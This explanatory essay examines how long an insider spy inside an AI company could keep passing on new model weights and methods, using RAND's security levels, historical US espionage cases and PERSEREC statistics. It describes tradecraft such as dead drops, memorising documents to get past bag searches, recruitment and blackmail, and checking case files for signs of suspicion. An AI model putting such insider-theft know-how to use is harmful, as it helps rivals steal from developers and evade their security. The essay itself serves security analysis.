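# How long a spy inside an AI company could keep supplying its new models

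## What is the worry about insiders who stay in place?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily to train a leading AI model and then replace it with a better one, often within months. If a thief copies the files of one model and leaves, the stolen model soon falls behind. But an employee who copies the files and keeps the job may still have a working login and the trust of colleagues when the company trains the next model. If that person can pass on each new model too, a rival gets a continuing supply.

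A model generation is a new model that replaces a company's previous best. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or secrets, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Former employees can also give away secrets, but only those they learned before they left.

### What a rival would want

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights file and enough computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because producing them accounts for so much of a model's cost. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and years of research. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens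 (a token is a word or part of one). The weights file for a leading model of that time was a terabyte or more, and its size makes it easier to guard.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes new model designs, better ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks that make it cheaper to run. This knowledge is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of it is bulky, like a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, but some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security called the SL5 Task Force, likewise said in a talk that a secret worth stealing may be only a couple of lines of code (Thiergart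 (2025), in *Security*).

Stolen weights give the receiver a working model at once. A stolen insight doesn't, but the receiver can apply it to every model it trains afterwards, as long as it has the chips, data and engineers to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve each model they built from then on. Better methods have brought large gains, halving the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

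Both kinds of secret also lose value over time, and an insider who stays in place can supply newer ones. Stolen weights become outdated when the next generation of models arrives. An insight loses its value when rivals discover it themselves or something better replaces it, which can take weeks or years.

How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the receiver wants. Luisa Rodriguez asked Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, about this on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo agreed that the arrival of better models matters if the concern is which country has the most capable ones, though even then one theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the concern is that someone uses a dangerous model to do something terrible, the arrival of a better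 model a few months later makes no difference. A group that wants one model for one attack needs only one theft, so the worry about a continuing supply is mainly about competition between states or companies.

### How a person comes to be a source

A *recruited insider* is someone who already has access when a foreign service or firm persuades them to supply secrets. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors for passing sensitive military information to China in return for bribes, and one of them pleaded guilty.

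A *volunteer* offers secrets unasked, as Robert Hanssen of the FBI did when he approached Soviet intelligence.

A *placed insider* already works for a foreign intelligence service before taking the job. For example, Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby as a Cambridge student and steered him towards the most sensitive parts of the British government.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. RAND's report lists Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence, as an example of persuasion, alongside bribery. But Cuban intelligence approached her while she held a clerical job at the Department of Justice, so she was already a placed insider when she reached the intelligence agencies. The timing matters because checks on job applicants have some chance of catching a person who has already been recruited, but no chance of catching someone who will be recruited three years later.

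Recruitment is also subtle. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a recruiter builds a story around what the employee already believes, such as that AI should be open to everyone or that its development should slow down. The employee may never learn which country is behind the request. The early favours are small, but once the employee has done a few things the company forbids, the recruiter can threaten to expose them. This threat could prolong the supply of models, because it gives a source who wants to stop a reason to continue.

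Nevo also used a calculation to explain why good staff are not enough of a defence. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the head of the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. The 98 per cent is illustrative and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up across a team.

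### RAND's security levels

People who discuss theft from AI companies usually use the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes how strong an attacker a developer's protection of its weights can withstand. RAND matches each level to a class of attacker, called an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), which it defines by people, time and money.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Upper end of one such operation |
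|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far fewer means but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | A hundred specialists, one year, $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
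| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access a state has built up over decades |

RAND's claims are more cautious at the higher security levels. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL4 can likely thwart *most* standard operations by state services. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the same about top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible". Since then, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has proposed a national programme to reach it, with personnel security as one of the main parts. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down detailed requirements, appeared in 2026. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

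SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that should stop them, but the insider RAND has in mind there is someone like a disgruntled employee, with good access and little help. An employee backed by a foreign intelligence service is part of a state operation, which falls under SL4 and SL5, so a company at SL3 is not necessarily protected against spies.

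RAND's scores for particular methods support this. Its experts estimated how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company with only ordinary security. Bribery and extortion scored no more than 20 per cent for the two weakest classes of attacker (OC1 and OC2), 60 to 80 per cent for OC3 and OC4, and above 80 per cent for OC5. Placing a candidate scored no more than 20 per cent for OC1 to OC3, 40 to 60 per cent for OC4, and above 80 per cent for OC5. RAND introduces each defence at the lowest security level where the matching attackers have a realistic chance of success, so protection against bribed employees starts at SL3 and protection against placed ones only at SL4.

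These figures are rounded expert judgements, and RAND reports that its experts disagreed widely about human intelligence and about the strongest attackers. "Success" means that the step helps an attacker towards the weights, which is well short of having them. The scores are also for a single operation, so a company can use the scale to see which attackers it should prepare for, but not to estimate how many model generations a source inside it would remain in place.

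Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic insights, against the same five classes of attacker. They address planted operatives at the fourth level, where the main defence is to limit the damage by dividing the company's secrets into sealed compartments, so that an operative who gets in reaches only one. The researchers write that detecting such a person "remains difficult", and they consider the fifth level's government-style vetting a more direct but still imperfect defence.

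### Why delay is worth having

If nobody can promise to keep out the most capable states, it makes sense to ask how long a defence would hold. Some people in the field accept that a determined state may get in eventually, and aim to make theft slow and costly. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the industry had started about three years late, but still argued that companies could make attacks "a lot more expensive". Such a goal can include a time limit, for example that a state's best effort would probably fail for two years.

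Delaying a theft is useful because secrets become outdated. Lead time is how long a developer's best model stays ahead of what a rival has. If a rival needs two years to extract a model that its owner replaces after six months, the owner keeps its lead even though the theft succeeds.

One of RAND's proposals would let researchers run any code they liked on the machines that hold the weights, but limit each person's output to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need a thousand months, more than 80 years, to remove a one-terabyte model. Fifty people, RAND's example of a cap on such accounts, would need 20 months if they all conspired and used their whole allowance for the theft. RAND advises a wide safety margin, since a compressed or partial copy might be good enough for a thief. The limit also doesn't protect insights, which people can memorize.

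Delay helps less against misuse, because a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands is still dangerous two years later, although the world has had two more years to prepare.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about a lasting supply, as opposed to a single theft, rests on four claims:

1. **A state can get a person inside.** It recruits an employee, accepts a volunteer or places someone of its own.
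2. **The person's access carries over to new models.** Whatever let him or her reach the secrets of one generation also works for the next.
3. **The person stays undiscovered for longer than a model generation.** This depends on the discovery rate, meaning the chance per year that an active spy is found, and on how quickly the company replaces its models.
4. **What the person supplies is useful to the receiver.** The receiver has the computers to run stolen weights, or the chips and engineers to apply stolen insights, and it gets them before they go stale.

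If all four hold, the state can stay close behind the company's best models for as long as the source lasts, without paying for most of the research. The company's lead shrinks to the time it takes the source to pass on the material and the state to put it to use.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. A company might be so hard to infiltrate that no state has a spy there. A spy might keep the job for a decade but never reach another model after the first, because need-to-know access limits people to the secrets their present task requires. Another might have access to everything but be caught within four months, before the next model exists. Or a spy might supply new models for years to an intelligence service whose country lacks the chips to use them.

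The conclusion needs all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 41 per cent chance. But they are probably not independent. A spy who asks for wider access to reach the next model may attract attention, which would make the second premise more likely to hold and the third less likely. The premises can also hold for one kind of secret and not the other. If the company strictly limited who could copy weights, the second premise would fail for weights, but the spy would still hear in meetings how the company was building its next model.

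## How did long-serving spies keep delivering new secrets?

The fullest public record of long-serving insider spies comes from American government agencies, because Congress and the agencies' inspectors general investigated at length after the arrests. John Walker of the US Navy, Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) spied for periods ranging from almost nine years to 21 years. These cases are good evidence of how a spy can keep supplying secrets, but they are among the most damaging known, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

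### John Walker, US Navy, 1967 to 1985

In October 1967 Walker was a warrant officer at the Navy's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money after opening a bar that barely paid. He photocopied a secret document listing the following month's settings for the KL-47, an American cipher machine. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to sell more. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, already had similar American papers from another spy. The matching markings convinced the KGB's station chief that the offer was genuine, and Walker left with a few thousand dollars in cash.

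The settings were valuable because a cipher machine can unscramble a message only if it has the same settings as the machine that scrambled it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code agency, issued key lists with new settings for each day. An enemy who captured a machine also needed a key list to read messages, and last month's list worked only for last month's messages.

In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo*, which carried a KW-7, the cipher machine that US forces used most. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the services had always assumed that the Soviets could not use a captured machine without the key lists. That same month, Walker began supplying the Soviets with lists for the KW-7. The NSA then modified the machine and kept it in use, but according to Station HYPO, a naval history blog, Walker sold the Soviets the manual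 for the new version as well.

The Soviets needed the machine once and a manual whenever the design changed, but they needed new keys for as long as they wanted to read new messages. If Walker had copied one key list and resigned, they could have read only a month of messages. Of the four spies, he is therefore the most like an insider who passes on each new AI model.

Walker later claimed that he mostly supplied old key lists, which the Navy guarded less carefully, and that the KGB told him to avoid future ones. His handlers allowed only two deliveries a year, which he said limited the current or future keys to a couple of months' worth annually. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him. But even expired lists would have been useful, because the Soviets could use them to decrypt messages they had recorded earlier. When Walker died, WRVO (2014) reported an FBI estimate that he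 had compromised at least a million messages.

His access to secrets depended on his postings. In Norfolk he was an armed forces courier, so he could carry documents to his room and photograph them there. On training duty in San Diego he saw fewer secrets and had to rely on a classified library behind several guarded checkpoints. He also forged papers showing that the Navy had renewed his security clearance. Serving on a supply ship, the *Niagara Falls*, restored his access but made deliveries harder. For one drop in 1972, he flew home from Vietnam and rejoined the ship in Hong Kong. In 1974 the Navy moved him back to Norfolk, where deliveries were easy but he would be near his wife Barbara, whom he wanted to avoid. He decided to retire and manage other people's spying instead.

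Walker sold cipher material himself until he left the Navy in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. By then he had found a successor in Jerry Whitworth, an old friend and fellow radioman who had re-enlisted in 1974 and was supplying secrets by the summer of 1975. Whitworth later held Walker's old post on the *Niagara Falls*, where he got some of his best material. He delivered key lists for several machines, including the KW-7, and information about the newest secure telephone.

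At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's KGB contact criticised him for recruiting Whitworth, and Walker agreed not to bring in anyone else. But Whitworth became nervous and left the Navy in 1983, and Walker turned to his own family. His son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, copied more than 1,500 documents. His brother Arthur, who owed him money, took repair records and damage-control manuals from a defence contractor. A daughter in the Army had refused to help in 1979.

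No security check found the ring. Barbara found a bag of classified papers within a year of Walker's first visit to the embassy, and he had taken her along to a dead drop (a hiding place where one side leaves a package for the other to collect). In November 1984, after their divorce, she told the FBI. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking vodka and recommended no follow-up. A month later, a supervisor noticed the report during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after he left 127 documents from the *Nimitz* at a drop. By then the KGB had paid him about $1 million, according to FBI Studies (2015).

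### Aldrich Ames, CIA, 1985 to 1994

Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he began to spy. From 1983 he headed the branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and secure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), found that in this post he could get access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. He also had permission to meet Soviet officials and assess them as possible recruits, which gave him an innocent reason to be seen with them.

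In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, Ames handed in an envelope at the Soviet embassy. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered to help the CIA, and asked for $50,000. He thought he was giving away almost nothing, because the CIA already believed that the KGB controlled these people. He told the committee's chairman that he had meant it as a one-time deal. The KGB paid in May. In June, without being asked, he handed over several pounds of documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He could not fully explain why he went on, but part of his reasoning was that these sources were the people most likely to expose him. Later that year the KGB promised him another $2 million.

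The CIA then moved him repeatedly, and most of the moves gave him something new to sell.

| Period | Post | What he could reach |
|---|---|---|
| September 1983 to October 1985 | Counterintelligence branch chief for Soviet operations | CIA cases involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide |
| October 1985 to July 1986 | Language training | Mainly what he already knew |
| July 1986 to July 1989 | Branch chief in Rome | True names of agents, planned meetings and agents' reports |
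| September to December 1989 | Western Europe branch chief, Soviet division | Nearly all the division's operations in that region |
| December 1989 to August 1990 | Czechoslovakia branch chief | Cases in that country and, through a promotion panel, the records of all operations officers of one grade |
| October 1990 to August 1991 | Counterintelligence Center | American double-agent operations |
| September to December 1991 | Working group on the KGB | The Soviet division's staff and records, but not its current operations |
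| December 1991 to February 1994 | Counternarcotics Center | Little on Russia through his job, but more through his computer |

Ames also tried to get better access. After Rome he asked to return to sensitive Soviet cases, which his supervisor thought "brazen". He offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases and suggested himself as deputy head of the Moscow station. None of this worked, and by 1992 he was complaining to the KGB, "My lack of access frustrates me". In Rome he had handed over inches of paper at each meeting, but in Washington he had to use dead drops, which held much less. In the autumn of 1993 a change to the CIA's computer system let him reach more classified files again. He copied them to disks, but the FBI arrested him before he could pass them on.

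A rule about access may have cut off part of the supply much earlier. In January 1986, after the Soviets arrested several sources, the CIA's Soviet division sharply reduced the number of people who could see its new cases. The new cases appeared to survive, but Ames was in language training at the time, which may explain their survival just as well as the rule does. The improvement also misled some officers, who later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem.

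That was one reason the CIA took so long to find him. In October 1986 it set up a team of four to study the losses, but the team made no formal list of suspects. The KGB planted false explanations for the arrests. The investigators also spent months on a theory that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow.

In November 1989, a colleague of Ames reported that he seemed to have had little money before his posting to Rome, that his wife's family was not wealthy, and that he now owned an expensive house. He had paid $540,000 for it in cash. The only investigator on the case found three large cash transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. In 1991, Ames passed a second lie-detector test, and the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

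In August 1992, bank records showed hundreds of thousands of dollars going into Ames's accounts, and investigators matched many of the deposits to dates when he had met his Soviet contact. The FBI has primary responsibility for countering espionage inside the United States (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 1997), but the CIA did not formally tell FBI headquarters what it knew about Ames until 1993. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, more than four years after his colleague's report. By then he had received perhaps $2.5 million, and the Soviets had executed ten of the CIA's agents.

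### Robert Hanssen, FBI, with breaks from 1979 to 2001

Hanssen spied in three separate periods, 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). These add up to about nine of the 21 years between his first offer to spy and his arrest.

He first offered to sell secrets to the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, in November 1979, eight months after joining a counterintelligence squad in New York. The GRU paid him at least $21,000. In the spring of 1981, his wife caught him reading a message from the GRU. He told her part of the truth, confessed to a priest and broke off contact with the GRU.

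During the break, he moved into jobs that gave him far more to sell. He worked in the FBI's budget unit, where he saw material from every part of the intelligence division, and then in its Soviet Analytical Unit, whose staff knew about the bureau's most sensitive Soviet sources. In October 1985 he wrote to the KGB under a false name. By then the FBI had moved him to a surveillance squad in New York, but much of what he delivered came from the post he had just left. In 1987 he returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor. He later told the Inspector General's staff that he had found the job "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the access it gave him. Over six years he supplied thousands of pages and dozens of computer disks, including plans for nuclear war and the names of Soviet sources. The KGB paid him three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash.

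Hanssen stopped again in December 1991. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the Inspector General's office was sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had just begun a new hunt for spies. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and told him he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The officer refused his package, and the Russians complained to the US government. The FBI investigated but did not identify him, while he followed its progress on FBI computers.

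His last posting shows that a job title may reveal little about access. The FBI had decided that he was a poor manager, and in 1995 it sent him to an out-of-the-way liaison job at the State Department, where nobody supervised him for six years. But the FBI gave him a computer connected to its case files. He ran thousands of searches, many of them for his own name and address, to check whether he was under suspicion. The system recorded searches, but the FBI did not review the records unless someone had already made an allegation. In 1999, short of money again, he used what he found in the files to resume spying for the KGB's Russian successor. It paid him $50,000 that August.

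For years the FBI was convinced that the spy worked at the CIA. It pursued an innocent CIA officer and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff. In late 2000, it received information that identified Hanssen. The Inspector General's public summary does not say what this information was or who provided it. The FBI brought Hanssen back to headquarters with the offer of a senior job so that it could watch him. It arrested him in February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement, after he left a package at a dead drop.

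### Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency, 1985 to 2001

Montes was the only placed insider of the four. In 1984 she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice and a part-time graduate student. She was angry about American policy in Nicaragua, and when a fellow student who worked for Cuban intelligence introduced her to a Cuban official, she agreed at once to help. She visited Cuba secretly in March 1985, applied to the DIA in June and started there in September.

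In the plea negotiations, her lawyer stated that the Cubans had directed her to the DIA and helped with her application. She always denied it, and the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) leaves the question open. She had also applied to other government bodies. Either way, she understood that the Justice Department could not give her the current secrets she wanted to pass on.

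Montes kept her access because she stayed in one agency and was very good at her work. She began as an analyst on El Salvador and Guatemala, switched to Nicaragua in 1990, and in February 1993 got the Cuba post she had been looking for. She became a leading military analyst on Cuba, briefed senior officials and won awards. Her superiors kept giving her more clearances, and she joined several closely restricted programmes between 1999 and 2001.

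She also never took a document home. Guards at the DIA searched bags at random, so she decided to memorise what she read and write it down later. From about January 1986 until late 1998, she met Cuban handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants in the Washington area. If she kept to that schedule, they met more than 200 times. She limited her computer searches to subjects she could explain as part of her job. She said she would have refused payment, so colleagues had no sudden wealth to notice.

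The bag searches kept the documents in the building but could not stop her from memorizing them. Similarly, limits on copying files do not protect algorithmic insights, which a spy can remember.

Her employer twice had reason to investigate her more closely. She admitted during a routine review in 1991 that she had given false information on her job application. The reviewers had some concern about her honesty but renewed her access because the lie was six years old. A co-worker reported her in April 1996, after Cuba shot down two planes belonging to the exile group Brothers to the Rescue. He found her behaviour during the crisis odd and suspected that she was helping Cuba influence American opinion. A DIA investigator interviewed her that November, could not substantiate the allegation and closed the matter.

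Meanwhile the FBI was looking for a Cuban spy whose name and employer it did not know. One clue was that the person had travelled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Investigators at first assumed the spy worked at the CIA, and the agencies were slow to share information. Once DIA and FBI officials connected the clues to Montes in late 2000, the investigation went quickly. The FBI wanted to watch her for longer, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 she was about to join a team that would assess damage from the bombing of Afghanistan, so it arrested her on 21 September. A Pentagon counterintelligence official told the Inspector General's office that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

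### Secrets delivered once and secrets that had to be renewed

An agent's name is new information only the first time a spy delivers it. In June 1985, Ames identified two KGB officers who worked for the FBI, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. When Hanssen also named them in October, he only confirmed what the KGB already knew. A spy can keep supplying new names only if the employer keeps recruiting agents and the spy keeps hearing about them. This became harder for Ames as his access narrowed.

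Each key list expired on a fixed date and gave no help with the next, so the buyer needed every new one. Other secrets went out of date more gradually. Hanssen's reports on an active spy hunt and Montes's reports on American plans for Cuba were useful until the situation changed, and then the buyer wanted an update.

A single delivery of model weights has lasting value, as an agent's name does, but a rival that wants to keep up needs the weights of each new model, just as the Soviets needed each new key list.

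The comparison with Walker is weaker once the deliveries stop. An eavesdropper without new keys can't read any messages sent after the last key list expires. But a rival can keep using the models it already has, which work as well as before, so it falls behind only as fast as the company improves. Catching an insider would therefore protect future models but would not recover those already stolen.

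### Why the supply continued

Long careers gave these spies time to collect knowledge and move between posts. Even a pause in spying could help. Hanssen resumed in 1985 with secrets he had learned while inactive. Poor performance did not end Ames's access. The CIA knew that he drank heavily and worked badly, and the head of its Soviet division wanted him out, but other managers kept finding him places. Montes had a reputation for good work, and her employer rewarded her with access to more secrets.

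**Broad access** gave the spies their material and also made them harder to find. After the FBI lost Motorin and Martynov, it tried to list the employees who had known about them. Its control of documents was too poor to make the list, so it investigated nobody. The CIA eventually named 198 employees who had access to its lost cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for closer attention. Need-to-know access would have reduced what each spy could deliver and shortened the list of suspects after a loss.

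**Weak checks on trusted staff** were common to all four cases. Someone close to each spy raised the alarm before the authorities were ready to act. In 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but a supervisor dismissed the report.

| Spy | First report to the authorities | Arrest | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Former wife, November 1984 | May 1985 | About six months |
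| Ames | Colleague, November 1989 | February 1994 | Over four years |
| Montes | Co-worker, April 1996 | September 2001 | Over five years |
| Hanssen | Brother-in-law, August 1990 | February 2001 | Over ten years |

These delays look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. The CIA also received a tip about another officer in the Soviet division who was spending more than his salary. It investigated him for a year and found that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. An organisation that acted on every such report would accuse many innocent people. But the FBI could have reviewed Hanssen's computer searches without accusing anyone, and the Inspector General's office concluded that such a review would have marked him as someone to investigate.

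People are also generally reluctant to believe that a trusted system has failed. The U.S. Naval Institute compares the Walker case with the Second World War, when Admiral Karl Dönitz was still assured that his U-boats' messages were secure after the British captured a German naval cipher machine in 1941.

**Replacement recruits** kept secrets coming after the first spy lost access. Only Walker managed this. With Whitworth's help, his ring supplied cipher material for years after Walker left the Navy. Others considered it. Hanssen suggested that the KGB approach his best friend, a military attaché, and the KGB asked Ames for leads on people it might recruit inside the CIA.

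But every person Walker approached could also expose him. In 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymous letters to the FBI offering to reveal a spy ring, but he lost his nerve before agents could trace him. Walker's daughter Laura, whom he had tried to recruit five years earlier, persuaded her mother to go to the FBI.

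## How long do spies usually last before they are caught?

Walker, Ames, Hanssen and Montes lasted far longer than most known American spies. The best figures on the rest come from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department. Its researchers collect publicly known cases from the late 1940s onward in which American citizens spied or tried to. They published four sets of results between 1992 and 2017, each covering more people than the last.

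*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people. The authorities stopped 54 of them, about a quarter, before they had passed anything on. Another 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for five years or more. Herbig gives no median, but the start and arrest dates her appendix lists for each person give a median of about two years from first act to arrest. For 36 people, or 17 per cent, that time was ten years or more.

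### How the figures changed over time

Herbig sorts the 209 people by when they began to spy.

| When they began | People | Stopped before passing anything | Under a year | One to five years | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) |

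The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent of those who began before the 1980s to 26 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig calls this "heartening", but failed attempts explain the first drop. In the 1980s many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets for money, and the FBI or military investigators caught them straight away. Among people who did pass something on, the share who lasted at least five years was about the same for the first two groups, at 40 and 42 per cent, and fell to 25 per cent for the third.

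The dates in the appendix show a similar pattern. The median time from start to arrest was about three years in the first group, under a year in the second and about two years in the third. The number arrested ten years or more after they started fell from 19 to 14 to 3.

The latest group also committed a different mix of offences. Nearly everyone in the first two groups committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, but only 78 per cent of the latest group did. The others include people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, and some of them never planned to keep supplying anyone for years.

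In all three groups, the risk of being caught was highest in the first year. Of the 209 people, 92 lasted no more than a year, and 56 of the other 117 lasted at least five. Those who got past the first year may have lasted partly because routine staff checks rarely find someone who is already spying. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002, second edition) lists at least six people who had passed a security screening and kept their clearances while they were spying.

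### Volunteers fail early and recruits last

About 60 per cent of the people who began spying in 1990 or later were volunteers, and 40 per cent were recruits. PERSEREC uses "recruit" broadly, to include placed insiders such as Montes and people whom a friend or relative drew in. People drawn in by a friend or relative made up about 40 per cent of the recruits in this group.

How long a spy lasts depends a great deal on whether they volunteered or were recruited, and by whom. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 spies. The authorities stopped 44 per cent of the volunteers before they could pass anything on, compared with 12 per cent of those recruited by friends or family and 4 per cent of those recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Of this last group, 42 per cent lasted five years or more.

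Herbig's 2017 list shows the same gap at the long end. Ten years or more went by between start and arrest for 26 of the 87 recruits, but for only 9 of the 120 volunteers. (Two people do not fit either category.)

Volunteers fail early because they have to find a buyer, and the FBI watches the obvious buyers. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, counted at least 16 people since 1976 who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy with an offer. Each time, FBI agents met the would-be spy, bought the material and made an arrest. Robert Haguewood, a Navy petty officer, was caught after he told a stranger in a bar, who turned out to be an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

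A recruit does not have to make that first approach, and often gets help from the intelligence service. Wood and Wiskoff describe how a Polish intelligence officer slowly drew in William Bell, a project manager at Hughes Aircraft, and how the Soviets trained Robert Thompson of the Air Force in Germany. Recruiters also choose whom to approach. Herbig and Wiskoff found that people who succeeded in passing information had a median age of 34 when they began, compared with 24 for those who failed. They also found that the successful group was better educated and more often civilian.

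In 1978 Congress also passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to secretly approve wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents. The court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994. Taylor and Snow give the Act much of the credit for the arrests of the 1980s. Excluding defectors, they found that 23 per cent of the spies detected up to 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38 per cent from 1978 onwards. Wood and Wiskoff, however, could not tell whether the authorities had become better at catching spies or the spies had become less competent.

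For an AI company, the record of recruited spies is probably a better guide than that of volunteers. A state that wanted a lasting source there would have good reason to choose a suitable employee and approach them first. Watching embassy telephones would do little to catch that employee. But a volunteer who isn't caught making first contact can also last a long time, as Walker and Hanssen did.

### A second count gives more long careers

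Taylor and Snow built their own list of 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying, and estimated how long 132 of them had spied. The median was about one year. A third of the 132 acted only once, and another third lasted five years or more. Twenty-three people, or 17 per cent, lasted at least ten years, the same share as in Herbig's list.

The share of spies who lasted five years or more is lower in the four PERSEREC editions than in Taylor and Snow, and fairly steady, at 23, 21, 26 and 27 per cent. Much of the difference comes from which spies were counted. Taylor and Snow include Julius and Ethel Rosenberg and other spies of the 1940s, many of whom worked for the Soviets for more than ten years. The PERSEREC researchers moved most of that generation into a separate database after their first edition.

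The two lists agree less well on individuals:

- **Robert Kim**, a Navy intelligence analyst who passed information to South Korea, has a career of 17 years in Taylor and Snow's list and five months in Herbig's.
- **Jonathan Pollard**, who spied for Israel, has nine years in the first and 17 months in the second.
- **Steven Lalas**, who spied for Greece, has two years in the first and 16 in the second.

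It is hard to measure how long spies last, mainly because their start dates are uncertain. Arrests are public record, but often only the spy and the foreign service know when the spying began, and both have reasons to lie. Herbig dates the start of Montes's spying to 1980, several years before the meeting at which she agreed to help Cuba. Wood and Wiskoff call their durations "working estimates".

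Arrest dates can also mislead, because some spies stopped long before they were arrested. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008, third edition) describes Robert Lipka, a young soldier who worked as a clerk at the National Security Agency. He began stealing documents for the Soviets in 1965, left the job in 1967 and broke off contact in 1974. The FBI arrested him in 1996, after a KGB defector had brought out files that named him. His case lasted about 30 years if measured from start to arrest, but he had access to new secrets for only about two.

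### The spies nobody has found yet

Every list leaves out spies who haven't been caught. The figures include a spy who began in 2010 and was caught within a week, but not one who began that year and is still spying. Recent groups of spies therefore seem to last less time than they really do.

The PERSEREC editions make it possible to watch this happen, because three of them report on people who began in the 1980s.

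| Edition | People who began in the 1980s | Stopped before passing anything | Less than 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 48 | 28 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 2008 | 70 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| 2017 | 74 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

In 1992, only 8 per cent of the group had lasted five years or more, and by 2017 the share was 26 per cent. The number of failed attempts hardly changed, because the authorities had found nearly all of them at the time.

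Late discovery explains only part of the growth. Wood and Wiskoff closed their list in June 1991, so nobody who began after mid-1986 could have reached five years. Their figure also includes one man who began in 1990. Later editions used wider inclusion rules. But between 2008 and 2017 the group gained four people, and only the longest category grew. The group that began before 1980 gained two, again only in the longest category. The new names include Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn, who both began working for Cuba in about 1980. The FBI arrested them in 2009.

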